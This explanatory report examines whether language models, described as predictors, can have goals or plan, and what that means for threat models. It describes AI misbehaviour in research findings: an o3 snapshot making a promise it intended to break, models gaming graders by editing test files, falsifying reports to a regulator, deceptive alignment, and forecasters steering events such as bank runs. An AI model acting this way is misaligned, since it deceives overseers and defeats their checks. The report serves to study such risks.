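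The second rival might do better with stronger models, however. The models tested had 6.9 billion weights, answered questions with two options, and had no reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for completing a task, which is where usefulness for a goal would matter most. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

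### Choosing a character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah develop the same idea into a general account of chatbots. They say a model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

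On this account, training a model to give a certain response should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. Marks and colleagues apply this rule to experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code when users had simply asked for code. The models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This no longer happened when the researchers changed the prompts so that users explicitly asked for insecure code. The rule fits both results, because a person who plants a security flaw is probably malicious if they do it secretly but may just be obliging if they were asked to.

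If models learned only the behaviour in the examples, this result would be unexpected, because the code was the same in both cases. But Marks and colleagues were explaining published results, not predicting them in advance. Some independent support comes from researchers who studied GPT-4o after similar training. They found a pattern of internal activity that controlled much of the bad behaviour and also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

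Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any person or character would count against their account. But the pool of characters is very large, and includes saints, swindlers and the fictional AI that turns the world into paperclips. When they started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". This is good evidence that the model drew on stories, since it is hard to see why post-training would have rewarded that goal. But a kind continuation would also have fitted a character. The account rules out much more when someone specifies the character beforehand, as Tice and colleagues did when they chose the documents.

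This account also has to explain mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute them to the underlying network, which they think is trying to portray a competent assistant but lacks the ability, just as an author who is bad at arithmetic will write a mathematician who gets sums wrong. Their explanation seems reasonable, but it resembles the Bayesian's reply that people only approximate the ideal answer. Testing it would require a separate measure of what the network can do.

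### Whose preferences are they?

Chatbots can have goals under the persona account. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals to the Assistant, just as readers attribute them to a character in a novel. They leave open whether the network has any other goals. It could be a neutral engine that runs the character, or more like an actor with its own aims, who could drop the part. Anthropic says in its summary that it is less confident about whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

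In one experiment, researchers wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and says that a coin toss will decide between them. Heads means a simple problem about dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, some with heads and tails swapped, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model it came from typically gave each side about 50%.

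The model was predicting the user's words, not the Assistant's, and a good predictor of coin tosses would have stayed near 50%. Post-training had evidently made the model a worse predictor here by shifting its predictions toward what the Assistant would prefer. This could reflect a preference outside the Assistant character, or just a learned habit of avoiding text that leads to harmful requests. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle which explanation is right.

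### What kind of prediction succeeded

None of these successes depended on assuming that a text predictor has no goals. The cipher experiments concern errors, and systems with goals can make the same errors. A proofreader who badly wants to catch every mistake may still read "owl" as "own" in a familiar phrase. The slip reflects the proofreader's reading habits and is almost no evidence about the proofreader's goals.

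The experiments on training text are, if anything, evidence against inferring from the training objective that a model has no goals. They worked because text describes agents who want things, and a model trained on it can come to choose as those agents would. A choice between two written options is still weak evidence of a goal, since the model faces no obstacle and has no chance to try again. But to show from the training objective that a model has no goals, someone would have to name a behaviour that learning to predict text could not produce. Novels, histories and repair manuals are full of people finding another way round an obstacle, so learning to predict text could plausibly produce that behaviour too.

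## Whether producing one token at a time excludes planning

Finding a way round an obstacle often takes planning, and many people think that a system that produces one word at a time can't plan. A person can imagine several endings to a story and reject most of them before starting to write. A language model commits to one word, then to the next, and can't go back to change either. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) reports a growing belief that such a model is merely an "impressive improv artist".

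A system that outputs one token at a time may still work out in advance what comes later. People also speak one word at a time, and they can know how a sentence will end when they start it.

### What the chain rule allows

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is a product of next-word probabilities:

$$P(w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) \times \dots$$

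Producing one token at a time doesn't rule out any kind of text, including text that was planned. A novelist might work backwards from the murderer's confession. A program that had all of that novelist's next-word probabilities, and drew its words from them one by one, would write novels as well plotted as the novelist's.

A rhyming couplet shows how a later word can affect an earlier one. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Suppose a poet ends the second line with "rabbit" 60% of the time and with "habit" 40% of the time, and has so far written "His hunger was". If the line is going to end with "rabbit", the next word is "like" 90% of the time, as in "like a starving rabbit". If it is going to end with "habit", the next word is "like" only 10% of the time. The probability of "like" is therefore

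$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

If the poet used "rabbit" only 20% of the time, the same sum would give 26%. To predict the middle of the line correctly, a system has to account for the likely endings in some way, but it might have learned the 58% figure without representing a rabbit at all. The chain rule shows that a next-token predictor could write like someone who plans, but not that any model does plan or that training will find the right probabilities.

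One of the more careful versions of the objection concerns time. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the argument of Kambhampati and co-workers that a system which takes constant time over each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". A model performs a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so some problems must be too big for it to solve before its next word. That limits how far ahead it can plan, but planning a rhyme six words ahead is a small problem. A transformer can also reuse the results of calculations it made at earlier tokens.

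Another version of the argument is that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, it has about an 87% chance of going wrong somewhere in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this is a failure to carry out a plan. The model may still have learned a good plan, and a surrounding program could check for mistakes and go back. The calculation also assumes there is only one right answer, which is true of a long multiplication but not of a letter to a friend.

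### A puzzle that ordinary training doesn't teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the real question is whether next-token training teaches models to look ahead, and they designed a puzzle to test this. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, and each point is labeled with a random number. The model receives a shuffled list of the links between points, then the start and the goal, and has to write out the path from one to the other.

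Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 31, and the links are 18→31, 7→4, 90→66, 52→18, 4→90 and 7→52. The correct path is 7, 52, 18, 31. The only difficult step is the first, choosing between 4 and 52, and it becomes easy if you work backwards from 31.

In ordinary training, the network predicts each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens as input, even if it would have written different ones itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the network has to predict 18, the 52 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 52. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

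The cheat works for every number except the first choice. Once a network has learned it, only that choice still produces much of a penalty, and the penalty gives very little information about how to improve. To choose correctly, the network has to chain several look-ups together, and getting most of them right doesn't reduce the penalty. If there were ten possible operations at each of five steps, only one combination in 100,000 would work.

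Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 of these puzzles, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The networks fit the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, they did no better than picking a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal, as one would expect if they had learned the cheat.

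The researchers then trained networks to write the same path backwards, from the goal to the start. Even small networks with no earlier training could learn this. These networks still produced one token at a time, so that can't have been why the others failed.

According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), the puzzle has been used as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task, and as a reason to suspect similar limits on more complex planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest the example of fiction, where an author may invent a character's past to resolve a conflict that appears earlier in the book. A network that sees the conflict and the past before it predicts the resolution may learn to work out the resolution without ever learning that the author had to plan the past first. This is plausible, but they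 admit it would be hard to test, and ordinary text has many more clues than a list of random numbers.

### Preparing for later words

Next-token training does reward some preparation for later tokens. The penalty at a later token depends partly on what the network calculated at earlier ones, so the training algorithm also adjusts those earlier calculations to reduce that penalty.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested two possible explanations for other researchers' finding that a model's internal activity at one word carries information about later words. The network might calculate things it will need later even though they don't help with the next word, which the paper calls pre-caching. Or the calculations that help with the next word might also happen to help with later ones. To separate the two, they trained some networks "myopically",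 by blocking the adjustments that penalties for errors on later words would normally make to earlier calculations.

The researchers first used an artificial task in which a network had to calculate certain values before it needed them, because it couldn't calculate them all at once. In one version, the ordinary network had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one had an error of 1.03, compared with 1.26 for answering zero every time. So transformers can learn to prepare when a task requires it.

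On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model had an average log loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic network typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. A network that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic network therefore got most of the benefit of the earlier text without preparing anything. But pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, with 2.8 billion weights. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models trained on next-token prediction can look beyond the next token when their training task requires it.

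### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence that a language model can plan comes from a 2025 study by Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic, who looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhyming couplets. They trained a second network, one easier to interpret, to imitate the model's calculations. Its parts, called features, often correspond to recognisable things, such as a particular word.

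Given the line about the carrot, Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with the ending, because "like" leads up well to a rabbit but not to a habit.

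The researchers also activated features for words that had nothing to do with the poem. In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time, usually after writing a line in which the word made some sense. This fits the definition of planning given at the start, since a representation of a later word shaped the earlier ones. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Claude may have been improvising, or their method may have missed the plan.

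*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of evidence into explicit criteria. A feature counts as part of a plan if it points to a word that the model hasn't yet written, and if suppressing it early on changes the next word, changes at least one word on the way to the planned word, and stops the planned word from appearing. If a feature makes a difference only immediately before the model writes the word, the model is improvising.

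By these criteria, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, improvised its answer to the same line about the carrot. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" had no effect until the last word. However, a model might settle on a rhyming sound without settling on a word, and these criteria could miss that.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which Python numbers 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma after the list's name. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and produced a program that failed its test. But this small model did not always plan. In other programming tasks it improvised, and sometimes it switched between the two from one token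 to the next.

### Planning for "an accountant"

A plan may be as short as two words. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to take into account the word that will follow. Qwen 3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, while the smallest models in the family always chose "a".

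The larger model had active features for "accountant" before it wrote "an". Switching off such features made models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them when a model had chosen wrongly often corrected the mistake. Hanna and Ameisen require experiments of this kind because predicting a model's later words from its internal activity isn't enough to show that it plans, since a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable without planning.

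They also suggest why training might produce so little planning. If a model doesn't plan for "accountant" and predicts "a" instead of "an", it receives a small penalty, but the training text then supplies the correct word. During reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, so this kind of training may encourage more planning. Their experiments on finished models didn't test this hypothesis.

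### Do most models plan their rhymes?

Maar and colleagues think that language models can plan ahead while producing one token at a time. In 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, they measured how internal activity differs between lines that rhyme with, say, "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick". Adding this difference to a model's activity at the end of a first line could change the rhyme of the second. One model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after the researchers pushed it towards rhymes with "night".

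To check whether the middle words of a rhyming couplet were leading up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word, then asked the model to fill in the last word again. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would explain. This happened with every model they tested, and they call implicit planning a universal mechanism.

That seems too strong. For most of the models, the method worked well only at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme. Changing the activity there is rather like giving the model a different word to rhyme with, so a new rhyme isn't much evidence of a plan. The result about the middle of the line is better evidence, but Hanna and Ameisen got a weaker one in a similar test on Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion weights. They could change the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the new middle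 of the line didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. Their analysis suggests that these models begin the second line with little planning and, near its end, look back to the first line for the rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same pattern in much larger models. At the line break, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other two almost never did, because they still relied on the rhyming word itself rather than the information at the line break.

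Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B seem to carry a rhyme forward from the line break, while many other models retrieve it from earlier text. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B is in the second group and is more than twice as big as Gemma 3 27B.

### How many steps ahead?

Rhyming takes little foresight, so the path-finding puzzle is a better measure of how much planning models can do. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a version in which the model has to name only the first step, immediately and without writing anything down. A longer path requires more hidden steps of reasoning. They trained each model on paths of a single length, so it couldn't learn short paths first and build up to longer ones. They counted a length as solved if the model did clearly better than guessing for at least one number of paths.

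| Model | Longest path solved, in steps |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models, on paths longer than those in their training | 8 |
| Models trained to write out their steps | 20, the most tried |

The small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, so the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan found isn't complete. Ordinary next-token training can teach a network to look a short way ahead. But GPT-4o, which is vastly larger than the small transformer with its 1.6 million weights, managed only two more steps. Greater size mostly helped with puzzles that had more paths, rather than longer paths.

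Much of the difficulty is in finding the method. Fine-tuned models trained directly on six-step paths never did better than guessing, but some trained on shorter paths could then solve six-step ones. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and co-workers, who trained small transformers on a mix of short and long paths and got them to look at least 15 steps ahead. So the figures in the table aren't a limit on what a transformer can compute before producing its next token. They also come from a puzzle with no helpful clues, and newer models may do better.

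Writing out the steps raises the limit greatly. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backward from the goal, the models learned to solve 20-step puzzles after 20 training updates. Each written step becomes part of the input, so the model needs to find only one link at a time, and it gets separate feedback on each. This also answers much of the objection about constant time per token, because a model that needs more time can write more tokens. Current reasoning models routinely do this before they answer.

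A model can keep some of the benefit of writing out its steps after it stops writing them. Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write its steps, then gradually removed them from its training. When there were only two paths, it could then solve six-step puzzles without writing any steps, twice the length it had managed before.

But a model doesn't always make its choice in its written reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and co-workers, who nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify them. In those cases the answer probably came first and shaped the reasoning, which means the reasoning followed a hidden plan.

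### An agent that plans its moves

The plans described so far are all for text. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, so looking ahead helps. The network produces one action at a time, much as a language model produces one token at a time. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning and gave it no planning procedure or model of the game.

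Bush and colleagues define planning more strictly than this report does. They say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They trained simple programs to predict, from the network's activity, which squares the agent would cross and which way it would push each box. These predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and the agent sometimes seemed to replace a short, blocked route with a longer one. Its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait for five moves before acting.

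They then altered the plans. On 200 specially designed levels, the agent normally took the shorter of two routes. By changing its internal activity, they made it solve the level by the longer route in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer of the network they changed. Similar changes in random directions did this about 30% of the time. Redirecting a box succeeded less often, at rates between 56 and 81%.

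Producing one output at a time therefore doesn't exclude planning, whether the outputs are words or actions. Reinforcement learning on a task that needs foresight produced an agent that plans, even though the agent outputs only its next move. This result doesn't show that reinforcement learning has the same effect on language models, which have a different structure and can often plan in writing.

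### Planning a text and pursuing an outcome

A novelist can mention a knife in chapter three to prepare for a murder in chapter twelve without wanting anyone to die, because the plan is about what will be on the page. Similarly, when Claude leads up to "rabbit", it is preparing for a word that it will write itself, and nothing outside the text has to respond. This foresight within a text is hardly any evidence that Claude wants something to happen in the world. Calling the rhyme an outcome wouldn't change this, for the same reason that MacDermott and colleagues exclude a system's own actions from their measure of goal-directedness.

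The Sokoban agent is different because its plans are about boxes. Where a box ends up depends on the walls as well as the agent's moves, so the agent has to predict what each push will do. Its reward in training depended on what happened to the boxes. Both facts make it much more natural to say that the agent has a goal, though only within a very small world.

A system can also have a goal without planning, as the chess endgame table does, so a model could be goal-directed even if no test found hidden planning in it.

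To connect planning with a goal in a language model, researchers would have to find a plan that extends beyond the text it is writing. Suppose a model is trying to get a refund for a customer. Its internal activity or written reasoning should contain a prediction of how the shop will reply, and changing that prediction should change the email the model writes. If the shop refuses, the model should try something else, such as a complaint to the bank. Researchers would not expect this from a model that was only composing a plausible email, unless someone asked it for another one.

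## What the description implies for particular threat models

A threat model is a specific causal account of how a system could cause harm. People who worry about AI have several, and the claim that a system is "only a predictor" bears on each differently. In some, the harm would come from the system predicting well. In others, it would come from something that training added, or that developers meant to keep out but didn't.

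### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some predictions can help make themselves come true. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money. In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the makers of a machine built only to predict accurately increasingly worry that it will steer events to make its predictions come true. In the terms used here, they fear that a system that fits the training reading could come to fit the aim reading.

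Suppose a popular app forecasts the chance that a restaurant will be full on Saturday. A high figure makes people hurry to book, and a low one makes them doubt the food. Suppose also that forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% would each confirm themselves, so that if the app shows 5%, the chance really is 5%. All three forecasts would be perfectly accurate, but the expected log loss is 0.20 nats for 5% and 95%, and 0.69 for 50%. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise expected loss would therefore pick 5% or 95%, with no preference between a full restaurant and an empty one, because either forecast makes the outcome more predictable than 50% does.

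Training on fixed records never rewards that choice, because the record stays the same whatever the network forecasts. So the training reading gives some reassurance about this threat if the training was ordinary pre-training. The accuracy reading gives none, because all three forecasts are accurate.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens if a forecaster does try to get the best expected score. (A scoring rule is proper if honest forecasts get the best expected score when forecasts have no effect on events. Log loss is an example, with the sign reversed.) They imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a bank. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the real probability becomes

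$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

If the system announces 10%, 60% or 90%, the real probability matches the announcement. But according to the formula, expected log loss is lowest for an announcement of about 97%, which makes the real probability about 94%. The expected loss is then 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the truthful announcement of 10%. A system that minimised its expected loss would therefore almost certainly cause a run for an improvement of 0.08 nats, when announcing 10% would probably have prevented one.

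It would also exaggerate, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is typical. When a forecast is already correct, a small exaggeration barely raises the log loss, because the loss is nearly flat around the true probability. But the exaggeration also moves the outcome closer to certainty, which lowers the loss by more. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one, and in their simulations errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

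Classical work on scoring rules assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that removes the incentive to manipulate. Oesterheld and colleagues also find rules for such questions that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to honesty as one likes, provided that the forecast has only limited influence. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, so changing the scoring rule would not solve the problem in general.

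Developers can also retrain a model on the results of its own forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a model that performs best when its own influence on the data is counted from a stable model, which is the best fit to the data its own use produces. The paper proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. In the bank example, if the first published forecast is 50%, runs happen 48% of the time. The next forecast is 48%, runs happen 45% of the time, and the forecast drifts down towards 10%. A forecast that starts at 70% drifts up towards 90%. The end point depends on which side of 60% the forecast starts, not on the size of the loss there.

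A newspaper could thus cause a bank run with a system that isn't trying to cause anything. That is still a harm, but the remedy for a drifting system is to restart it from a lower figure. This wouldn't work on a system that steers, because it would go back to 97%.

Comparing forecasts that readers see with forecasts that are withheld could distinguish a merely overconfident forecaster from one that steers events. The overconfident forecaster will exaggerate in both cases, while the one that steers will exaggerate only when readers see the forecast. One kind of training to watch for is reinforcement learning that publishes each forecast, waits for the outcome, and rewards the model according to how accurate the forecast was. Unlike training on past records, this would reward the model for making events predictable.

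### Predicting someone who has goals

Much of the text that language models learn from is by people who want something. Jacob Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that predicting such text well involves inferring what its author believes and wants. Andreas considers a collection of documents whose authors are each consistent but disagree with one another. Although the collection contradicts itself, a good predictor that has seen the start of one document should identify the kind of author who wrote it and continue as that author would.

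In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus makes a related distinction between a language model and the characters that appear in its output. On this view, the model is a bit like the laws of physics, which have no goals but apply to people who do. So a model can have no goals even when its output comes from a character who has them.

The threat arises if "statistical predictor" means that the model's outputs match the true conditional probabilities. When the text so far is an embezzler's, such a model will continue with what an embezzler would do next. In a novel this is good writing. But an agent program turns some of the text into commands, so if the model predicts that the embezzler would order a bank transfer, the program sends the order and the bank moves the money.

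The character can also change along the way, because the model's own output becomes part of its input. Suppose a model is keeping a company's books, and the text so far makes it 99% likely that the bookkeeper is honest. Honest bookkeepers make an entry that looks like concealment 1% of the time, and embezzlers do so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one such entry raises the probability that the bookkeeper is an embezzler from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Even if the model produced the first entry by chance, that entry then counts as evidence about who is writing when the model predicts what comes next.

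If this account is right, a simulated goal should come and go with the context, so a goal that survived a complete change of prompt would be evidence against it. A base model's characters should be about as competent as the people in the training text and make their typical mistakes, as the chess program that imitates experts does. The account would not explain an agent that was far better at breaking into computers than anyone who has written about it.

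Reinforcement learning could supply one. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean the high-level features a model uses to simulate personas, which lie between the input and the features that select tokens. It argues that a reward can act only on the motivations a model tries out. Suppose a model writes a hundred programs that pass their tests. In ninety-five it simulates a conscientious programmer, and in five it simulates someone out to beat the tests by any means. All hundred receive the same reward, so training strengthens both characters. If nothing had ever prompted the model to play the second character, training could not have strengthened it.

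After enough training on reward, the character no longer corresponds to any author in the training text, so the model's output is no longer an accurate prediction of what such an author would write. We can still describe the model as simulating a character, but that doesn't help us predict its output until we know which character the reward has produced. If we knew it was simulating a Victorian governess, for example, we could predict a good deal about what it would write.

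### A goal that forms during training

The goals discussed so far belong to characters. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four co-authors asked whether a network could acquire a goal of its own. They pointed out that training searches for weights that score well, and might find a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its goal is not guaranteed to match what training rewarded.

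In a well-known example, developers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it. It still jumped over obstacles competently, so it fits this report's definition of goal-directedness fairly well, with the end of the level as the goal.

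Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about a case they called deceptive alignment. In this case, a network has a goal that extends beyond its training, and it predicts that training will alter it if it scores badly but will eventually end. The network then has a reason to score well, so it behaves as its developers want until training can no longer alter it.

*No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a 2023 LessWrong post, uses the training reading to answer the worry that language models might pursue long-term plans. Pre-training scores a network only on predicting the next token. The post argues that any goal that formed inside the network would therefore be about the next token, and that a system with only that goal would have no reason to make a plan whose results come next year.

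Calling an AI system a statistical predictor accurately describes what pre-training rewards. If a network made a slightly worse prediction now to bring about some later event, its penalty would increase, and the next weight update would weaken that tendency.

But the training loss depends only on a network's outputs. Suppose one network predicts accurately and wants nothing, while another predicts equally accurately because it hopes to survive until 2030. If they give the same probability to every token, they have the same loss, and training favours neither. Which one a developer gets then depends on which is easier for training to find. On that question, the forum argument is stronger than its critics usually allow. The scheming network would need to know that it was in training and spend some of its limited capacity on working out what to do about it, without improving its loss. Pre-training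 alone therefore seems very unlikely to produce such a network, though the argument doesn't rule it out.

The argument also includes an unnecessary concession that a base model has a goal about the next token, when the model may have no goal at all.

Once reinforcement learning starts, the system is no longer trained only to predict. An agent that books a flight gets its reward after dozens of actions, so a network that accepts an awkward step now for a better result later will score higher. A description of the training then has to include what the agent was doing and what earned the reward, and even that may not be enough to predict which goals it will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents often pursue unintended goals outside the situations they trained in, and that nobody has a principled way to predict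 which. They trained agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks, observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and identified salient features as a driver of which goals the agents pursued. This suggests, for instance, that a bright yellow coin and a dull grey one might lead to different goals even if they earn the same reward.

### Learning to please the grader

If a reward comes from a grader (a program that runs tests, or another model that reads the answer), a model could learn to aim at whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model acts just like one that wants to do as the developers intend.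 To tell the two apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader.

The researchers did this by fine-tuning on invented documents. One set, for example, described a world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers list comprehensions to for-loops, two equivalent ways of building a list in Python. Each set contained about 4,600 documents, including screencast scripts, company style guides and meeting transcripts. The documents described only what people or graders prefer and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because a model might simply have imitated that behavior.

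Early trials changed only one belief at a time, which didn't work because a model that learned that the grader liked comprehensions might infer that users probably liked them too. The experiments therefore always set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops, and another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference, and a wish to please users can't explain the difference.

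To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right target in nearly every test. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

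They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Behavior changed much less when the conflict was between users and leadership, or between either of these and a fictional European law. These comparisons are a useful control, because if later snapshots were just better at absorbing documents, they should have become more responsive to every authority.

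The same approach works for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| What the documents taught the model | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
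| The grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A second test, in which a model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator, gave the same pattern. In one transcript the late snapshot recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, went on to reason that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and then made the promise intending to break it. (Højmark and colleagues say that they picked out the transcripts they print.)

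The Hugging Face incident left open whether an agent persists because it wants to pass the grader or because training made it persist at everything, and these results bear on that question. A model that persists at everything should have broken its promise about equally often in both rows, but the late snapshot did not. Although this finding is about o3 rather than the agents in the incident, it shows that the question can be answered.

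Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in which the models learned to cheat by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain these larger shifts.

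The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, on mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. It may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model has had, or on what kind. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the documents didn't work. Until someone shows that the Olmo models took in the beliefs and acted on them in other ways, it is hard to say how much this null result counts against the earlier finding.

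### Why a reward might spread a trait nobody rewarded

No one at OpenAI set out to reward caring about the grader. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how a trait can spread anyway, with an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for evolution. In its simplest form it is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if not, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that attempt's weight, and bars mean averages. The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get larger multipliers. So a trait spreads if it correlates with success, whether or not it causes the success.

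Suppose the model reasons about what the grader will check in 20 of 100 attempts at a task. Twelve of those 20 attempts pass, as do 32 of the other 80. If one round of training doubles the weight of every attempt that passes, the 20 attempts have 32 of the total weight of 144, and the trait's share rises from 20% to 22%. The equation gives the same increase, 0.032 divided by 1.44. The increase from one round is small, but if the pass rates stay the same, the share reaches 49% after ten rounds and 78% after twenty.

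The trait might also become more common without being useful itself. Perhaps the model thinks about the grader mainly when it is thinking hard, and only the hard thinking helps. The trait's share would then rise just as fast as if the trait itself helped. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning. This makes the general mechanism credible, but it also means that a rise in a trait during training doesn't show that the trait was useful.

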